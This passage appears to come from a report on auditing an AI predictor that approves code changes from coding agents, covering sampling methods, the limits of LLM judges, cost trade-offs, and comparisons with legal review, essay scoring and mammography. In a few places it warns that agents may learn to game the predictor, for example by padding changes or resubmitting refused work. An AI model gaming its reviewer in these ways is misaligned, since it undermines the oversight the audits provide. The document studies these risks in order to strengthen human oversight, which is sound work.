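Suppose 500 of the 9,500 accepted changes are doubtful and contain 50 of the 95 bad ones, while the other 9,000 contain 45. The table compares four ways to divide 300 checks. The typical error is the standard error of the estimated number of misses.

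| Doubtful changes checked | Other changes checked | Bad changes found, on average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (simple random sample) | 284 | 3 | 54 |
| 57 | 243 | 7 | 44 |
| 100 | 200 | 11 | 46 |
| 200 | 100 | 20 or 21 | 64 |

With 100 checks in the doubtful group and 200 elsewhere, engineers would typically find 10 bad changes in the doubtful group and 1 elsewhere. Each of the 10 is counted five times and the other one 45 times, so the estimated total is 50 + 45 = 95 bad changes. Without the weights, the estimate from 11 bad changes in 300 checks would be 348.

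Sampling the doubtful group more heavily finds more bad changes for engineers to repair, but it improves the estimate only modestly. With 200 checks in that group, the estimate is worse than one from a simple random sample, because only 100 of the other 9,000 changes are checked and each fault found among them counts 90 times. The predictor was wrongly sure about these faults, and an audit guided by its confidence scores tends to miss them too.

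*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of choice by sampling items for human labelling in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the models' predictions. The company may still want to sample high-stakes changes more heavily, regardless of the effect on the overall estimate. If it needs to know that fewer than 1% of accepted payment changes are bad, it has to check about 300 of those changes.

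### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers already use a similar audit. In US litigation, each side has to hand over relevant documents, sometimes from a collection of millions. Lawyers narrow the collection with search terms, technology-assisted review (a model trained on human reviewers' decisions), or both. In an elusion test, they then read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that is relevant is the elusion rate. The discarded documents correspond to the accepted changes in the code pipeline, since nobody would look at either without an audit.

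*There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains part of the test's appeal. When few documents are relevant, a random sample of the whole collection must be very large to contain enough of them.

In 2023, Philip Favro ruled on a dispute about an elusion test in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent case in which the court had earlier appointed him to help with disputes over email evidence. Favro describes elusion testing as standard practice and notes that the parties can agree on a benchmark in advance, such as 2%. Deal Genius had found 2 relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 that it had discarded, or 0.08%. But it had discarded 662,502 documents in total, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained, compared with just 54 produced by the searches in dispute. The 95% confidence interval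 for the number remaining runs from about 70 to 2,000.

One further search then found 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro thought this raised doubts about the test's reliability. It is weak evidence, though, because a 0.4% sample of the documents would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. His other reason for caution is stronger. A huge discarded pile can contain many relevant documents even if they make up a tiny share of it. He ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search.

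The elusion test has the same gap as an audit that covers only accepted changes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a hypothetical review of 5 million documents.

| | Documents | Checked | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
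| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Lawyers who sample only the unreviewed documents would be assuming that the reviewers made no mistakes, and would estimate that the process found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%, mostly because the reviewers wrongly discarded so many relevant documents.

Real reviews show similar gaps. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared ways of checking a large document review in Irish litigation. In five of their comparisons that ACEDS cites, the elusion-based estimate of the share of relevant documents found was 16 to 36 points too high. Where the gap was largest, that estimate was 91%, while sampling all the groups gave 55%. ACEDS also describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave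 in which an elusion test gave an estimate of 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%.

Courts in two large US cases have rejected plans to rely on an elusion test alone. The article was written by an adviser to the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, who therefore has an interest in stricter testing, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that interest.

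For the code pipeline, this means also auditing the changes that the predictor escalates to engineers. If the engineers approve a bad change, it reaches the codebase even though the predictor correctly escalated it.

### Combining a few checks with many predictions

The predictor labels every change, but engineers can check only a few. Two methods combine the predictor's labels with the engineers' checks to estimate the share of bad changes in a whole batch.

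The Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978, reverses the formula given earlier for the share of changes that a predictor rejects, y = (1 − m)x + f(1 − x). If the company knows the miss rate m and the false rejection rate f, the share of bad changes is

x = (y − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the worked audit, m was 32% and f was 3.1%. If the predictor rejects 8% of the next 10,000 changes, the estimated share of bad changes is (0.08 − 0.031) / 0.647, or 7.6%. But the audit only narrowed the catch rate to between 42% and 91%, so the true share could be from about 5.6% to 12.5%.

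The correction can also give a negative share, as it would if the predictor rejected only 2% of changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar points in peer reviews, set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of pairs, which was its false-positive rate. That rate came from 3 mistakes in 94 cases, so the true figure could be from about 0.7% to 9%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

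Prediction-powered inference starts from the predictor's average verdict and subtracts its average error on a sample that people have checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it as a general method, and note that the version for averages resembles an older technique from survey sampling. For the pipeline, the formula is

share bad = share rejected in the whole batch − (share rejected in the sample − share bad in the sample).

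For example, suppose the predictor rejects 5% of 10,000 changes and engineers check a simple random sample of 1,000. By chance, the predictor rejected only 44 of these, or 4.4%. The engineers judge 27 (2.7%) to be bad, of which the predictor rejected 18 and accepted 9. The estimated share of bad changes among all 10,000 is 5% − (4.4% − 2.7%) = 3.3%.

A tuned version gives the predictor less weight. It adjusts the human result by a fraction λ of the difference between the predictor's rates on the batch and on the sample. The best λ here is about 0.4, which gives 2.7% + 0.4 × (5% − 4.4%) = 2.9%. The table shows each method's result for the same 1,000 checks.

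| Method | Estimated share bad | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 2.7% | ±1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3% | ±1.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.9% | ±0.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.6% | ±1.8 |

The untuned method does worse than ignoring the predictor, because the predictor disagrees with engineers on 35 changes in the sample, more than the 27 that are bad. Tuning fixes this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictor is biased. But the company has to estimate λ, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned method can therefore do worse than human labels alone when labels are few and the predictor is weak. For normally distributed data, beating n human labels alone requires a correlation of at least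 1/√(n − 2) between the predictor and the labels, or about 0.1 with 100 labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labels are a random sample of the same batch. It also proves that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is equivalent in large samples to the best estimator available. The worked audit uses that estimator, which calculates the share of bad changes separately for accepted and rejected changes, then averages the two shares, weighted by group size.

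The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the company wants to reuse old labels on a new batch. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction remains valid if the base rate changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation.

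But the error rates may change if the company switches coding agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a judge built on Mistral Large recognised correct answers to biology questions. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of his comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models gave high confidence that the worse model was better. Because J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, a low J also magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The company should therefore check fresh changes from each new agent before it reuses the correction.

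### How much labelling a predictor can save

The tuned method cut the margin of error only from 1.0 to 0.9 points, and no method could have done much better with the same random sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that adding a judge's verdicts can make a set of human labels worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. This holds for any unbiased method, however many verdicts the judge gives. In the example ρ is about 0.5, so 1,000 checks are worth at most about 1,340. To match the precision of 1,000 unaided checks, the company would still need about 740. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such samples.

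Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. In the pipeline, the judge's accuracy is how often the predictor agrees with engineers, and the model's accuracy is how often the agent's changes are good. The predictor agreed with engineers on 96.5% of the sample, and 97.3% of the changes were good, so the limit applies. It also applies to any other predictor that agrees with engineers at least 50% of the time but no more often than one that approves everything.

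High agreement with engineers does not guarantee that a predictor will reduce the need for human checks. If 3% of changes are bad and a predictor rejects a random 3%, it agrees with engineers on about 94% of changes and rejects the right overall share. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with quality, so the company needs as many human checks as before.

Dorner and colleagues tested accept-or-reject judging on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on MT-Bench. The judges less than doubled the value of the human labels in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They report that gains in earlier studies rarely exceeded 50%. Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction with seven judges on chatbot comparisons, and none made it more precise than a direct estimate from the same human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

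The limit is looser if checking is easier than doing the work. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could make a set of labels as informative as one up to four times its size. This may be realistic for some code changes, such as when the predictor can run tests that the agent couldn't. Stratified sampling can also help somewhat. The limit applies only to measuring the share of bad changes, so it doesn't restrict how many changes a good predictor can decide. But it does mean that a company can't use the predictor's own verdicts to avoid most of the work of auditing it.

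### Deciding in advance when human review returns

The company should decide before the first audit which results will lead it to reinstate human review, because people will be tempted to explain away a bad result once the pipeline depends on the predictor.

Suppose the company can tolerate 1% of accepted changes being bad, but not 3%. It could restore human review whenever an audit of 300 accepted changes finds seven or more bad ones. If the true rate is 1%, an audit will trigger this rule by mistake about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 3%, one audit will trigger it 80% of the time, and at least one of two audits will trigger it 96% of the time. Lowering the limit from seven to five would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

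A stricter rule would restore human review unless the audit shows, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below 2%. With 300 checks, this rule allows only one fault, so a predictor with a true fault rate of 1% would fail about 80% of the time. With 1,000 checks, it allows 12 faults, and the same predictor would fail about 21% of the time.

Some faults should trigger a response even if they occur only once. After one leaked password, the company might return every change that touches passwords to human review while still using the predictor for documentation changes. The company should also set the size and schedule of its audits in advance. If it checks a running total every day and reacts to the first high figure, it will have more false alarms than these percentages suggest.

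### Blinding and double checks

Auditors who know that the predictor accepted a change may look at it less critically. ACEDS lists this among the causes of misleading results in document review, where reviewers may know that every document they are checking had been discarded.

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the 300 accepted and 100 rejected changes together and remove the predictor's verdicts. About 11% of the mixture would be bad, compared with 1% of the accepted changes alone, and this higher rate should also help auditors stay alert.

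Even blinded auditors make mistakes, and when faults are rare, a few mistakes can determine the result. If auditors wrongly mark 1% of good changes as faulty, they will report about three faults in 300 accepted changes even when there are none, so all 95 estimated misses could be due to auditor error. If they overlook 45% of real faults, as the engineers did in the invented test with planted faults, the three they found imply about 173 misses. The estimated catch rate would still be 68% if they overlooked the same share in both groups, so a plausible catch rate is not evidence that the auditors are careful.

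A second auditor should therefore recheck the three reported faults and a random sample of the 297 changes that passed, without seeing the first verdicts. Rechecking the three faults takes an hour, and if one turns out to be harmless, the estimate falls from 95 misses to 63. Rechecking only those faults would bring back verification bias, because it can remove false alarms but can't find faults that the first auditor overlooked. Rechecking a sample of perhaps 60 passed changes takes 20 hours. One fault in that sample would imply about five in the 297 and add roughly 157 to the estimated number of bad changes in the codebase.

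## Deciding whether the predictor can replace human review

A predictor that misses more bad changes than engineers do can still be the better choice, because engineers' time is expensive. The decision depends on how much harm the extra misses would do compared with how much the company would save on reviews.

### Expected cost per change

Under any arrangement, the expected cost of handling one change has three parts, which the company adds together:

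- base rate × miss rate × harm done by a missed bad change
- share of good changes × false rejection rate × cost of a false rejection
- cost of reviewing.

Suppose 2% of changes are bad. Engineers miss 25% of the bad ones and the predictor misses 40%. Engineers and the predictor each wrongly reject 20 good changes in every 1,000 changes, so false rejections cost the same either way. An engineer's review costs $20 and the predictor's costs 10 cents, so the predictor saves $19.90 per change.

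Of 1,000 changes, 20 are bad. Engineers let 5 of them through and the predictor lets 8 through. Dropping human review therefore saves $19,900 and puts three more bad changes into the codebase, so it pays only if a missed bad change costs less than about $6,600. The general formula is

break-even harm = saving per change / (base rate × difference in miss rates) = 19.90 / (0.02 × 0.15).

This calculation doesn't use the agreement rate. In the example, the predictor could agree with the engineers on anything from 94.7% to 99.7% of changes, and the cost of letting it decide alone would be the same. Agreement is 99.7% if the predictor misses the same five bad changes as the engineers plus three others, and both refuse the same 20 good ones. It is 94.7% if the predictor and the engineers make none of the same mistakes.

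The base rate matters a great deal. The next table keeps the same miss rates and the same saving.

| Base rate | Extra bad changes per 1,000 | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.75 | $26,500 |
| 2% | 3 | $6,600 |
| 5% | 7.5 | $2,700 |
| 20% | 30 | $660 |

The loss from each missed bad change matters just as much. At a base rate of 2%, and ignoring false rejections, a company that loses $1,000 on each missed bad change pays $25 per change with human review and $8.10 with the predictor. If it loses $20,000 on each, it pays $120 with human review and $160.10 with the predictor.

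The break-even point is also uncertain because the company has to estimate the miss rates. If the 25% and 40% came from 200 planted faults, and the predictor's misses were independent of the reviewers', the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 24 percentage points, which would put the break-even harm anywhere from about $4,100 to $16,600. If the predictor misses fewer bad changes than people do, as Anthropic's classifier did with plainly dangerous commands, there is no break-even point, and dropping review reduces both the cost of reviewing and the cost of missed bad changes.

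If the company uses a single figure for harm, it assumes that the predictor and the engineers miss equally serious faults. The formula then overstates the predictor's danger if its extra misses are mostly misspelled comments, and understates it if they are mostly security holes. The company can avoid this by doing the calculation separately for each kind of fault and adding the results.

### Rare catastrophes

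That approach fails for faults that are very rare and very expensive. Suppose one kind of change would expose the company's whole customer database, at a cost of $50 million. The $19.90 saving disappears if dropping review lets through one more such change in every 2.5 million changes.

No audit can rule that out. By the rule of three, the company would have to check about 7.5 million accepted changes without finding such a fault, and the pipeline takes more than twenty years to produce that many.

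Planted faults help a little. If the company plants 300 changes that would expose customer data and the predictor refuses all of them, its miss rate on changes like those is probably below 1%. But the test covers only the kinds of leak that somebody thought of, and the base rate remains unknown. (Engineers' miss rate on real catastrophes is unknown too, so keeping human review does not prove that the company is safe.)

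The company should therefore leave these changes out of the cost comparison. An average cost is also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the company. The company can instead require a person's approval for anything that touches customer data, as the Claude Code team does for some parts of its code. It can also limit the damage from any change, for example by releasing each one to 1% of customers first.

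### Degrees of replacement

The company has more options than reviewing everything or nothing. The next table uses the error rates from the example and assumes that misses are independent. When two reviewers judge a change, it is merged only if both accept it. When the predictor sorts the queue, it merges the 700 changes it is most confident about, one of which is bad. It rejects 32 and leaves the other 268 to an engineer.

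| Arrangement | Bad changes missed per 1,000 | Cost of reviewing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 8 | $100 |
| Predictor sorts the queue, engineer reviews 268 | 2.75 | $5,460 |
| One engineer | 5 | $20,000 |
| One engineer and the predictor | 2 | $20,100 |
| Two engineers | 1.25 | $40,000 |

Here, sorting is cheaper and safer than having one engineer review everything. It costs $5,360 more than using the predictor alone and prevents 5.25 misses, so it is worthwhile if a missed bad change costs more than about $1,000. The $6,600 figure therefore favors the predictor too much, because it compares only full review with the predictor alone. A company that can sort its queue should let the predictor decide alone only where mistakes cost little.

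When the predictor serves as a second opinion, an engineer still reviews every change, and the predictor flags some for another look. In the example, it flags three of the five bad changes the engineer missed. It also causes about 23 second looks at $20 each, so it pays for itself if a missed bad change costs more than about $190. The company needs evidence that the predictor catches faults engineers miss, and that engineers act on its warnings. High agreement with engineers counts against the predictor in this role, because a predictor that missed the same five changes would add nothing. Engineers should give their verdict before seeing the predictor's, to avoid anchoring.

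Sorting the queue with the predictor depends on its confidence scores. If they were useless, the 700 merged changes would contain about six bad ones instead of one, and total misses would rise from 2.75 to 6.3. The company needs to estimate a tight upper limit on the share of bad changes above the threshold, using a fresh sample, and to keep auditing what the predictor merges. It should also measure how many faults engineers miss in the changes they still review, since those changes are likely to be harder than average.

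**Replacing one of two reviewers.** Replacing the second engineer with the predictor saves $19,900 per 1,000 changes and adds 0.75 misses, so it breaks even when each miss does about $26,500 of harm, four times the figure for dropping the only reviewer. The alternative annotator test is relevant because it tests whether a model can take one person's place in a group. A more direct test is to count the planted faults that both members of each pair miss. Two engineers with the same training may miss the same faults. If they both miss the same three of the 20 bad changes, while an engineer and the predictor both miss the same two, the predictor is the better second reviewer even though it is worse alone.

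If the predictor alone decides which changes enter the codebase, and people only audit its decisions, the company needs evidence on everything a reviewer would otherwise have caught. That includes miss rates for each kind of fault, results on changes that an agent has learned to get approved, and regular audits. The company should also have evidence about outcomes, such as incidents and reverts, because no later reviewer will correct a mistake that the predictor shares with the people who supplied its reference verdicts.

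### Thresholds in automated essay scoring

Testing companies have faced this decision for longer than software companies. The guidelines they use most come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), who compared scores from a computer with scores from trained raters. As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) summarise them in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, there are three numerical criteria:

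- Quadratic weighted kappa between computer and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- The average computer score should differ from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for graded scores. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 2 and 4 counts four times as much as one between 3 and 4. The 0.70 figure comes from treating kappa like a correlation, in which case the computer's scores would account for about half of the variation in human scores (0.7² = 0.49).

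Williamson and colleagues intended agreement to be only one of five kinds of evidence. The others are how well the scoring method fits the purpose of the test, how the scores relate to independent measures, how well results carry over to other tasks, and what the consequences are for different groups of test-takers. Their guidelines are for computers that complement human raters in high-stakes tests.

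The thresholds do not work well for code review. With only two verdicts, quadratic weighted kappa is the same as Cohen's kappa, which falls when one verdict is rare. If mistakes are independent, two engineers in the worked example would have a kappa of only 0.31 with each other, so they would fail the 0.70 rule. The kappa between an engineer and the predictor would be 0.26, a drop of 0.05, which satisfies the second criterion even though the predictor misses 60% more bad changes than an engineer does.

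In a large-scale example of current practice, Texas used a scoring engine on 9.69 million written answers in its reading and language tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine alone scored about 72% of them. Human raters, who could not see the engine's scores, gave the final scores for the rest. These included a random sample of about 10% of all answers, sent as a check, and answers for which the engine had low confidence or found something unusual.

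The agency applied the same limits on the drop in kappa and the difference in averages, and required a kappa of at least 0.70 for total essay scores. It also required exact agreement to be within 5.25 points of the human rate. Every question met these criteria in the random sample. In the terms used above, Texas sorts the queue and audits the result. The company could copy this design, but the Texas criteria measure agreement with raters. Essays have no equivalent of a production incident to show that the raters were wrong.

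In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. None reached a kappa of 0.70, and the best reached 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, about the same as the 0.745 reported for two human raters, but on only 50 essays, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.85.

Rangel and Davalos then tried a formula that used only the number of words. With cut-offs set using 100 human-scored essays, it reached a kappa of 0.688, higher than any of the open-weight models. That is just short of 0.70 but only 0.057 below the human figure, so the formula would pass the test for the drop in kappa. Raters do tend to give longer essays higher scores. But if a testing company relied on word counts, test-takers would soon write very long essays, much as a coding agent may learn to pad its changes if the predictor rewards length.

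### The mammography trials

Breast cancer screening is a better example, because researchers can wait and see who develops cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to AI-supported screening. The AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

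The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, meaning AI support would pass if the confidence interval ruled out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% above the standard group's.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
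|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI support narrowly met the requirement that the upper limit be below 1.20, but the trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Although the trial included 106,000 women, there were only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group.

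The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret, because screening can raise its sensitivity by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers do not have this problem, so they are the better main outcome.

None of these measures shows how often the AI agreed with radiologists. If it had agreed with them perfectly, it could not have helped them find cancers they would have missed. The trial supports using AI for sorting and as a second opinion, but at least one radiologist still read every examination, so it provides little evidence about AI deciding alone. Gommers said in an announcement quoted by the medical news outlet AJMC that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI support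 reduced the reading workload by 44.3% in the trial's interim results. The same review describes a study in which one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, which is evidence for replacing one of two reviewers.

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues went further in a Spanish trial, letting AI clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had the standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same mammograms without leaving anyone unprotected. The AI method reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, and AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI method also found more cancers. A company can use the same design by having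 the predictor record its decisions for a few weeks while engineers still review everything.

Good results in one place may not carry over to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. It caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are probably low because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later. When the researchers ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, the mix of cases had changed enough that they had to reset its threshold.

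*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of research published up to 2025, concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. Interval cancer results were still pending from every trial at the time of the review. The Swedish trial has since reported some, but a radiologist still read every case in that trial.

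The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. A similar trial on a code pipeline could be much faster. The company would randomly assign half of its tasks to human review and half to the predictor, then count the incidents and reverts that it traces to each half. If the true rates are 5 and 8 missed bad changes per 1,000, the trial would need about 22,500 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pipeline produces that many in 23 days. If only half of the faults are found during the follow-up, the trial would need about 45,000 changes. Both numbers would be higher if some changes are related. The trial should exclude anything that could cause a catastrophe.

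### Whether matching reviewers is enough

Some people think the only fair standard for a predictor is whether it does as well as current reviewers. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* (2026) makes this case for exam marking. The association, whose members include technology providers, points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard. It argues that AI should be judged on whether it can make marking more accurate and consistent, even if it is not perfect. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and referred doubtful answers to people. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two human markers agreed.

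Waiting for better evidence can also let more bad changes through. Suppose there are 1,000 changes a day and 2% are bad. If engineers miss 25% of the bad changes and a predictor misses 15%, each month of continued human review lets through 60 more bad changes than the predictor would have. A five-year study would also end after people had stopped using the model it tested.

The main objection is that a predictor that matches reviewers can also repeat their mistakes. It may spread those mistakes more widely, too. If one engineer in forty doesn't know that a certain function is unsafe, about one in forty of the changes that use it will be approved for that reason. If the predictor also misses the problem, it will approve all of them, and an agent trained on its verdicts may learn to use the function more often. Human review and a predictor can therefore have the same average miss rate, even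 though the predictor is much more likely to produce many related failures at once. This risk is a good reason to ask for evidence about outcomes, especially since a company can collect it in weeks.

Some objections to replacing human review apply whatever the predictor's error rate. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, told exam boards in 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that it was also being cautious about bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), it added that students can challenge a mark only if someone can explain it, and that AI's explanations may be unreliable. It also wants evidence for each subject, since marking mathematics differs from marking English. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach had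 not changed, according to the notice BATOD reposted as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

Better evidence would ease some of these concerns, but others would remain even if AI made no more mistakes than the best examiner, because students expect a person to judge their work and answer for the result.

European law gives people a similar right. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, a contract makes the decision necessary, or the law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must have safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

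The European Commission proposed changing this rule in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights network, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The proposal was not yet law in October 2026, when the Council settled its position on the wider package but the European Parliament had not yet done so, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

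Article 22 does not apply to an ordinary code change, because approving one is not a decision about a person. It could apply if the company used a similar predictor to reject job applicants or refuse loans, and a low miss rate would not exempt the company. A reviewer who approves everything on the screen would not give applicants much protection, so a company that has to keep people involved should test its reviewers with planted errors too.

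The two sides therefore disagree partly about what review is for. If its purpose is to catch faults, as it mostly is for code, a predictor should replace human reviewers when it has been shown to let through less harm than they do. But if people are owed a decision by someone who can explain and reconsider it, better accuracy cannot justify removing the human reviewer, though it may justify giving the reviewer a predictor to help.

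### Conditions for a defensible replacement

A company that wants its predictor to approve code changes without human review could defend the decision if it met these conditions:

1. It limits the predictor to named agents, codebases and kinds of change, and tests again before adding any. Changes that could cause a catastrophe stay with engineers.
2. Before testing, it writes down the base rate, the saving and the harm of a missed bad change, and works out the largest gap in miss rates it can accept. In the worked example, if the harm is $5,000, the limit is 19.90 / (0.02 × 5,000), or 20 percentage points.
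3. The whole confidence interval for the gap lies below that limit. The 15-point gap from 200 planted faults would fail, because its interval reaches 24 points. If the gap stayed at 15 points, about 700 planted faults would be enough. Having engineers review them would cost $14,000, less than the company would save in a day, although planting five a day would take 140 days.
4. The result holds for changes written by agents that have trained on the predictor's scores or can resubmit refused work, if the company allows either.
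5. A randomised trial on low-harm changes finds no unacceptable rise in incidents and reverts.
6. Audits continue after the switch, and the company can act on a bad result. Reviewing 1,000 changes a day takes some forty engineers, and if they have all moved to other work, a rule that restores human review is empty. The company could plan instead to cut merging to 100 changes a day, which about four engineers can review.
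7. A named person answers for what the predictor approves and has the authority to switch it off. If its decisions affect individuals, they can ask a person to reconsider them.
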